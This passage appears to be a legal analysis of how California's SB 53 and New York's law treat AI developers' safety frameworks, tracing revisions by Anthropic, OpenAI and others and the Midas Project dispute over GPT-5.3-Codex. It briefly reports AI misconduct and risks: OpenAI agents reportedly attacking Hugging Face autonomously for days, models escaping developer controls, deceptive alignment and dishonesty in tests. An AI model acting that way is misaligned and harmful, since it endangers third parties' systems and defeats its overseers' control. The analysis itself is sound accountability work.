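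When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law does this only for commitments that a company includes in its statutory framework.

The Attorney General could object that a company should not be able to avoid the law by calling a document voluntary. Both statutes define a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to that definition, since it opens by calling itself a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". On this argument, a developer could have two frameworks and would have to comply with both.

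The stronger argument is that the statutes bind a developer only to its compliance framework, provided that framework is complete. They require "a" framework that covers the listed topics, and a developer meets that requirement by publishing one. If every other safety document were enforceable too, a company could reduce its legal exposure by publishing less about safety, which would defeat the purpose of a transparency law. The argument is weaker if the compliance framework omits a required topic and the company relies on its voluntary policy to cover it.

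### Can a compliance framework make a voluntary policy binding?

A legal document can make another document part of itself by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The clearest case would be a company writing in its compliance framework, "We will follow the safeguards in our voluntary policy." Those safeguards would then be part of the framework, and ignoring one would breach the adherence duty.

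OpenAI's wording is less definite. At the end of its section on responsibility for risk management, OpenAI writes that "additional detail about our deployment governance" appears in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. This sentence seems to refer readers to more information, and it contains no promise to follow the appendix. The case for treating the rest of the Preparedness Framework as binding is even weaker, because OpenAI mentions only that appendix in this passage and elsewhere reserves the document for its "own approach".

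But SB 53 requires a framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure its implementation, and OpenAI's brief section on this only names the companies responsible in the United States and Europe and states that they maintain suitable structures. If the Attorney General called this description inadequate, OpenAI would probably cite Appendix B, but it would then be hard to argue that the appendix is not part of its framework. The problem will be greater in New York, where the framework must describe in detail how the developer handles each topic.

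When a compliance framework incorporates a voluntary policy, the framework's wording also affects which version of the policy is binding. If the framework adopts the policy "as amended from time to time", any material change to the policy would also modify the framework, and the company would have 30 days to publish and justify the change. If the framework instead adopts the policy "as of 1 June", the company would have a statutory duty to follow the June safeguards until it revised the framework itself, even if it had since edited the policy. Failing to specify a version could lead to a dispute over which of these rules applies.

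Changing the Preparedness Framework could also matter legally even if the Frontier Governance Framework does not incorporate it. OpenAI commits to keeping the Frontier Governance Framework "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" as they relate to the California act and the EU code. If OpenAI dropped a procedure that both documents describe but edited only the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework would be out of date. OpenAI would have to revise it too, and would have to justify the revision if it was material.

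Anthropic has left some ambiguity about which documents it uses to comply. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it addresses the California, New York and EU requirements through public documentation "including its Frontier Compliance Framework". The word "including" implies that other documents help it comply, but these could be just the reports it publishes with new models. The word is too vague to turn the Responsible Scaling Policy into a statutory framework, especially since Anthropic has expressly called that policy voluntary.

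### Can a voluntary promise create liability in another way?

The misstatement rule covers what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in its framework or in a voluntary policy. If a company's policy says that an outside laboratory tests every model, and the policy stays online after the tests stop, that statement may be materially false. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty even if the compliance framework never mentioned the laboratory. Deleting the sentence would stop the company from repeating the falsehood, but the rule would not require it to resume the tests.

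A promise made outside both documents is harder to classify. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI systems more powerful). He described the wait as an experiment. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 March and its researchers start using it for this work on 5 March.

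If Anthropic has not added the wait to its compliance framework, the early start does not breach the adherence duty, and abandoning the wait would not require a notice under the revision rules. Amodei's essay is a public statement by the head of the company, so the misstatement rule could apply if Anthropic never intended to wait, or if it kept claiming to wait after it had stopped. If it sincerely intended to wait but later changed its mind, the original announcement would be much harder to call false, particularly because Amodei had presented the wait as an experiment.

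The statutes may nevertheless give Anthropic a reason to put the wait in its framework. Both require a framework to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and delaying researchers' use of a new model is one way to manage those risks. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these risks, so Anthropic could probably omit the wait there as a temporary experiment. New York requires detail, so the omission would be harder to defend if the wait is still an important part of how Anthropic handles internal use when that law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Once the wait was in the framework, starting research on 5 March would be a violation, and Anthropic would have to publish a justification if it shortened the wait to four days.

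## How have developers changed their commitments so far?

Most revisions so far have been to voluntary policies, because developers have had compliance frameworks only since December 2025. SB 53 did not govern those changes, but they are the best evidence of what companies do when they may rewrite their own safety commitments. Anthropic has the longest record. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Sorted by their effect on what Anthropic had promised, the revisions look like this:

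| Version | Strengthened | Weakened | Clarified or reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal oversight | Longer testing interval; a threshold for self-replicating AI no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Which attackers the next security standard must stop |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
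| 2.2 (May 2025) | | More insiders excluded from the security standard | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk reports and a public roadmap | Pause commitment dropped; stronger security becomes a recommendation | Company plans separated from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | AI research threshold; freedom to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Outside trustees may request external review and must approve the reviewers | | |
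| 3.3 (May 2026) | | | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Redactions in risk reports must be disclosed | Fewer staff see unredacted reports | AI research threshold again |

The list may be incomplete. A copy that ConductAtlas archived in October is dated 14 August 2026, which could mean a further revision or only an updated web page.

### What happened when Anthropic missed its own targets?

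Version 2.0 came with a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
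- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scaling-up of the model.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It also began tracking the gaps left by the missing techniques.

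Anthropic's explanation for the longer interval is reasonable. It had found that a three-month cycle led its teams to run tests frequently when they could have been improving them, and it said the three extra days had produced better results. But a short grace period would have covered a three-day delay, and Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. It also changed the safety margin rule to match what it had been able to do.

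Outsiders learned of the late evaluations because Anthropic disclosed them. If a compliance framework had contained the same deadline, missing it by three days would have been a failure to comply, even if it did no harm, and Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for the longer interval.

### Which commitments changed before Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and ASL-4 was for more dangerous models. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would not build ASL-3 models before deciding how to recognise ASL-4 models.

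Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. By then it had dropped the promise, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the published version history. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign" tests, which the current policy still lacked.

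Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's changelog in March 2025, explaining that it had decided not to keep the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The summary on its website did not mention this, so readers had to open the policy or a marked-up copy to find out. Under SB 53, a reason that appears only in a changelog at the back of a long document might not count as published "clearly and conspicuously".

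Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had required Anthropic to protect models from theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal one.

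That explanation addresses the change directly and would probably serve as a justification under SB 53. Anthropic's description of the revision as minor is less convincing. Although the edit changed only a footnote, that footnote determined which thieves Anthropic had to guard against. Anthropic was also about to release the first model covered by the standard, so a reader judging that model's safety would have wanted to know about the change.

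### What did version 3.0 remove, add and keep?

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 removed the policy's best-known commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic undertook to stop training more powerful models, or to hold back their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but version 3.0 has no such general commitment.

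The second change was to security. Protection against theft by states, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, became only a recommendation to the industry.

A third change received less attention. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which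 covered part of what an affirmative case would require, but it removed the obligation as its models were approaching the threshold.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. In its risk reports, it must assess the overall danger from its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. An outside reviewer is required only if a report covers a model above the new research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

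The other main addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it, and that it will keep old versions of the roadmap online.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic's rewrite lowered none of its existing safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security measures. The rewrite did weaken promises about future models, so a similar change to a compliance framework would alter the company's commitments without raising present risk.

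### Why did Anthropic drop the pause commitment?

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the press that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Fortune also said that the new policy left the company significantly less constrained by its own rules.

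The company also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in, and the results were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results gave it only a weak argument, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

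Finally, some of the safeguards might have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that its highest security level is not currently achievable. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, attributes the change more to faults in the old policy than to politics. He argues that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company might have to stop work for years, so they were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He does not think their conclusions were unreasonable, but he says he felt the pressure. In his view, ambitious but achievable goals do more for safety. One example was the ASL-3 filters, because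 the policy made many teams cooperate on work they might otherwise have neglected. The requirements for later levels seemed too remote to create much urgency.

His point about incentives is persuasive, especially because he saw the process from inside. But it applies to any burdensome commitment that the company itself decides when to trigger. Dropping the commitment removes the temptation to misjudge a model, but it also removes the protection the commitment offered if the company judged correctly. Anthropic could instead have given the decision to someone outside the company.

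### How did outsiders judge the rewrite?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They valued the risk reports, particularly because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They remained worried that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without disclosing more in return.

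Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, also credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he objects that people had already decided whether to support Anthropic, or to work there, partly because they believed it had bound itself. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change.

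Anthropic's policy always allowed amendments, and the company followed its own procedure for making them. But Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that its commitments were firmer. The dispute is therefore more about what Anthropic led people to expect than about what the policy permitted.

The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to go public. On 18 November 2026, the day before the offering, a group led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe.

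The statement does not identify the pledges. "Weakened" is accurate for the pause commitment, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic published the new text and a long explanation on the same day. "Quietly" better fits the promise to define ASL-4, which Anthropic removed with a note in a changelog.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the rewrite in an October reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises him as arguing that flexibility required both the new policy and the separate compliance framework. Amodei also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53. Calvin had criticised the compliance framework for containing no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of its models, a subject that SB 53 requires a framework to address.

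On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and doing so did the company real harm, and this pause may yet qualify. However, the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at will, whereas the old policy would have required it to put adequate safeguards in place, invoke an exception or amend the text first.

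### What has Anthropic changed since version 3.0?

Anthropic has published four more versions, and two of them changed the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In April, it explained that a model crosses the threshold by doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. Suppose a model lets every researcher do twice as much, but a shortage of computing power limits the field to advancing 30 per cent faster. A reader of version 3.0 could have concluded that this model had crossed the threshold, but under version 3.1 it clearly has not.

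In July, Anthropic ruled out another case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that progress continues at its usual pace. Anthropic wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that in this case the old trend might simply continue. Both edits have sensible explanations, and both excluded an interpretation under which a model would have reached the threshold sooner. This matters because the threshold helps determine when Anthropic must submit a redacted risk report to outside review.

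The April edit also shows how hard it is to separate clarification from change. Anthropic said on its website that neither of its main updates significantly altered the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it said that the new wording of the threshold involved "some substantive changes". If the policy had been a compliance framework, the first description would have suggested that Anthropic did not need to justify the edit, and the second that it might.

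Other edits affected who checks Anthropic's work. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.0, all employees with regular clearance could read the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic had described this as a safeguard because staff could object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 guarantees access to only 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason was that a growing company has to restrict its most sensitive information. In the same version, it promised to disclose, at least in general terms, when it redacts a public report.

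Anthropic has also changed its roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic then removed the goal from the roadmap and archived the original wording, so readers can compare the promise with the result.

Keeping the old wording goes beyond what SB 53 requires for frameworks, and Anthropic's procedure for revising the policy is also stricter than the statute's. The board must approve each change after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 would allow it another 30 days.

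### How have other developers changed theirs?

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. One of the four main risk categories in the first version, from December 2023, was persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI removed this category, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks from the main list to a group of topics for further research.

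The two changes would have had different legal significance in a compliance framework, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers nuclear and radiological weapons but not persuasion.

Google moved in the opposite direction on persuasion. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. A February 2025 revision had already added measures against "deceptive alignment", in which a model deliberately undermines human control.

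xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said that it would produce a revised version within three months. The final Risk Management Framework appeared in August, about three months late. It was more precise than the draft in some places. For example, xAI set a limit of one in two on how often a model may be dishonest in a particular test before deployment. A number like that makes a commitment easy to check, but a model could meet this one while lying in almost half of the test's cases.

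Compliance frameworks have a much shorter history. Apart from OpenAI's switch to a new document in May, the known changes since January 2026 have mainly been additions. No developer appears to have openly weakened a commitment in a compliance framework and published a justification, so the 30-day rule has yet to be applied to the kind of change that raises the hardest questions about it.

### Can a commitment lapse without any revision?

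Some policies contain an escape clause, which lets the company set aside a commitment when a stated condition is met, without changing the policy's text.

Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's first escape clause to its 2023 policy, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI might help to prevent. Anthropic broadened the clause considerably in version 2.0. The company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for government action. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, which is one reason the loss of the pause commitment troubled them less than it did others.

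Anthropic never used the clause before it rewrote the policy. Karnofsky argues that waiting to invoke it would have been worse, because rivals would have learned that a company can drop a safety commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Under the replacement policy, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

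Other developers have made similar reservations:

- *OpenAI* added a clause in April 2025 under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- *Google* wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopts the measures described there may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.
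- *Meta* reached a similar result through a definition. Under the framework it published in February 2025, a model poses a "critical" risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta's model may not meet the definition, and the duty to stop development would not arise.

An escape clause in a compliance framework could allow a company to weaken its safeguards with less disclosure than an amendment would require. Suppose a company promises to withhold a dangerous model until certain safeguards are ready, "unless a competitor has released a comparable model without them". A competitor then does so, and the company releases its own model. The company has followed its framework without modifying it, so it does not have to publish a revised framework or a justification. If it had deleted the promise instead, it would have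 had to publish both. Its transparency report for the model must summarise the steps it took under the framework, but neither act expressly requires it to disclose that it used an exception.

The clause's wording determines how much it protects the company. In this example, the Attorney General can check what the competitor released. If the other model had the safeguards, the exception did not apply and the company broke its framework. A clause that depends on what the company believes about its rivals is much harder to challenge. If the clause requires a public acknowledgement, as OpenAI's does, a company that includes it in its compliance framework must make that acknowledgement to comply.

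## Can a later revision excuse conduct that broke the earlier version?

The disclosure-only reading assumes that a court would judge a developer by the version of the framework in force when it acted. That assumption protects only a company that revises its framework before it acts. It also leaves open which version is in force during the weeks between adopting a change and publishing it.

### Can an amendment cure a completed breach?

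Suppose a company promises in its framework that before every release, a red team (people hired to attack a model's safeguards) will spend two weeks trying to get past the model's biological weapons filter. The company releases a model in January without this test. In February it publishes a new framework that omits the promise, along with a justification for the change.

The January release still broke the law. SB 53's penalty applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the company did not follow the only framework it had in January. The revision clause requires a developer to publish what it has changed, but does not excuse earlier conduct. The California Legislature knew how to write a clause that treats a developer as compliant. A developer that includes its transparency report in a longer document "shall be deemed in compliance", and a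 similar rule covers developers that follow a designated federal standard for incident reports. The act has no such rule for a developer that amends its framework after breaking it. New York's revision and penalty clauses match California's, so the result there should be the same.

The company could try to excuse its earlier breach by stating in the new framework that it "applies to all models released since 1 January". If that worked, a developer could ignore any commitment, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and then delete it retroactively. Even the disclosure-only reading does not allow that.

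The company has three possible replies. One is that the penalty clause refers to "its own" framework without specifying a version, and that by the time of a lawsuit the company has only the new one. This is weak, because raising a speed limit does not excuse a driver who broke the old one. The company has a better analogy in criminal law, where repealing an offence can sometimes end pending prosecutions. But in those cases the legislature has decided that the conduct no longer deserves punishment, whereas a developer that edits its framework is still under the statutory duty to follow it.

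The company could also accept that it broke the law and argue for a low penalty. Penalties depend on severity, and a well-reasoned justification for the amendment might show that the red-team exercise had never found anything that the company's other tests missed. Helping to reduce the penalty is probably the most useful thing a later amendment can do for a developer. It is also risky, because deleting a promise just after breaking it suggests the company believed the promise applied.

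The developer's remaining argument is that the old text never required the exercise and the amendment only clarified that text. OpenAI made a version of this argument in the first public dispute over the adherence duty.

An amendment immediately changes a company's continuing duties, but it does not excuse earlier breaches. If a company promises to monitor all internal use of a model and then switches the monitoring off, it remains in breach until it resumes monitoring or validly changes the framework.

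### Which version applies before publication?

A developer has 30 days to publish a material modification. Neither act specifies which version of the framework the developer must follow in the meantime, and two readings are plausible.

On the *adoption reading*, a change binds as soon as the company adopts it internally. The revision clause supports this reading because it requires a developer that "makes" a modification to then publish "the modified" framework, so the modified framework exists before publication. The statutory definition also supports it, since a framework's protocols must be "documented" but need not be public. OpenAI appears to assume the same in its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company to publishing material changes within 30 days of the update.

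Under the *publication reading*, only the published version counts. In SB 53, "comply with" and "publish" have the same object, so the framework a developer follows should be the one it has published. The 30-day clause sets a deadline for publishing and does not expressly allow a developer to act on the new text before publishing it.

The adoption reading makes the duty difficult to enforce. A company accused of skipping a safeguard could produce an internal memo, dated the week before the lapse, that removed it. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have required dated records of every revision, but SB 53 does not. Oddly, a company that never published the change would owe a penalty for failing to publish but could still argue that it had complied with its secret framework all along. A court could avoid this result by holding that an internal change takes effect only if the company publishes it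 on time, although neither act contains that condition.

Under the publication reading, a company that wants to weaken a safeguard must keep applying it until the new text is public. The main objection is that this makes the 30 days almost useless to that company. But publishing takes minutes, so a company in a hurry can publish on the day it adopts the change. The 30 days would still help a company that has agreed on a new text and needs time to write the justification, or one that has adopted stricter safeguards, since it can usually follow the new rules without breaking the old ones.

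The publication reading is better in California, because it keeps the public accurately informed and courts must construe the state's act liberally. The case is closer in New York, whose act contains no such instruction. A developer in either state could argue that a court should not penalise it for acting on a change that the statute gave it 30 days to announce.

### How would the two readings apply to one release?

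A hypothetical company has made the same red-team promise and tries to follow the revision rules. On 1 March, it uses the approval procedure in its framework to adopt a new version without the promise. On 10 March, it releases a model that no red team has tested. On 28 March, three days before the deadline, it publishes the new version and a justification.

| Date | Adherence duty: adoption reading | Adherence duty: publication reading | Could the transparency report mislead? |
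|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: safeguard dropped internally | No breach | No breach yet, because the promise concerns releases | No report yet |
| 10 March: model released | No breach | Breach | Yes, if it claims compliance and omits the change |
| 28 March: new text published | No breach | No new breach, but the one on 10 March stands | Yes, if the company leaves that claim uncorrected |

The result for 1 March depends on the kind of safeguard. If the company had switched off a filter that its framework required on models already in public use, it would have been in breach from that day under the publication reading. The result also depends on whether the company wrote the change down. If staff stopped running the exercise but nobody amended the framework, no new framework existed on 10 March, and the release was a breach on both readings.

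Suppose the company writes in the transparency report due on 10 March, "We completed every step our framework requires." This statement is false on the publication reading and literally true on the adoption reading, but even if it is true, anyone who checks the framework on the company's website will conclude that a red team attacked the model. The misstatement rule covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The good-faith exception would be hard to use, because the company knew that readers had only the old text.

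If the company instead lists the tests it ran and makes no claim about compliance, the report is less likely to mislead, though a reader might still assume that the red-team exercise took place. The safest wording, which would mislead nobody, would be "We removed the red-team exercise from our framework on 1 March and will publish the new text this month." On the publication reading, however, the release would still be a breach, because the company would have announced the change in a transparency report without publishing the modified framework.

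Publishing the new text on 28 March does not fully correct the record. Neither act requires a company to state when it adopted a change, so someone reading the new framework that day cannot tell whether the company dropped the promise before or after it released the model. Someone who first reads the 10 March report in April will compare it with the new framework and find nothing missing.

The company could have avoided all these problems by publishing the new text on 9 March. It would then have complied under both readings, and its report would have matched the framework on its website.

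### What did the Midas Project allege about GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public accusation under the adherence duty came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards OpenAI had not put in place.

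The dispute is about a table in the OpenAI framework that lists capability thresholds, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse "for external deployment". It also requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment". It does not mention how long the model can work without supervision.

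That condition appears in the risks column, where OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its technical controls could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied to every internally used model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it meant them to apply only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on its interpretation the safeguards were unnecessary.

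OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the table. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Protection against misuse addresses the risk of criminals automating their attacks, and protection against misalignment addresses the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls. If only a model with long-range autonomy can pose the risk of escape, misalignment safeguards may be unnecessary for a model without it.

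The Midas Project's interpretation fits the wording better. OpenAI put conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and could have added one about autonomy. A separate table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High capability in *any* of the main risk categories. The table lists this requirement as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI some room to argue, but the text of the requirement does not make the report depend on finding such autonomy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the language was not ambiguous. The article is based on the Midas Project's own tracking.

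### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, the company needed grounds for concluding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since its previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

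The OpenAI safety report contains evidence for both sides. The model solved none of the multi-stage cyberattack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside testing company. But OpenAI described the results of its own simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models use a computer terminal.

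OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its assessment. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but rated it High as a precaution because it could not rule this out. It also could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy, because robust tests were lacking, but in that case it relied on the absence of evidence. The framework does not clearly require the same caution in both cases. If OpenAI had applied that caution to autonomy too, it would have triggered the disputed safeguards even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

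OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter standard. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but reviewed the activity only afterwards. It wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI's own description suggests that it fell short.

### Could OpenAI have amended the framework first?

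Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model.

OpenAI could easily have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the framework's safeguards column, published the new text on 4 February and released the model the next day. If the Preparedness Framework was then its statutory framework, as seems likely, the release would have complied with the adherence duty on both the adoption and publication readings. But OpenAI would have had to publish a justification for narrowing a safeguard just as it released its model most capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

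An amendment on 4 February might also have come too late to excuse some of the conduct. The disputed safeguards concern large-scale *internal* use, and OpenAI's staff may have been using the model widely before its public release. If so, any breach began with that use, or on 1 January, when SB 53 took effect, if the use was already under way. An amendment could have ended the breach only from 4 February onward.

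Calvin's argument depends on the old text having required the safeguards. If it did not, OpenAI had nothing to amend and broke no commitment. But his argument shows why the adherence duty is more than a duty to disclose. OpenAI was free to remove the safeguards from its framework, but until it did, it had to comply with whatever the framework required.

### What has happened since February?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework in May, but this does not change whether its conduct in February was legal, for the same reason that an amendment would not.

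The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). The models had reportedly operated independently for days. This weakens any claim that OpenAI's newer models lack long-range autonomy, but it is poor evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By July, the Preparedness Framework was also probably no longer OpenAI's statutory framework, so failing to apply its safeguards would not by itself have breached the adherence duty.

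In September, the Midas Project made new allegations, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had not published the framework's risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

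The missing tiers do not clearly break a promise in the framework. OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not expressly commit to publishing them, and it uses tiers to estimate risk only "where appropriate and practicable". It is more serious that OpenAI published no assessment of loss of control. If it did one and left out the results, its transparency reports were incomplete. If it never did one, it probably broke the framework itself.

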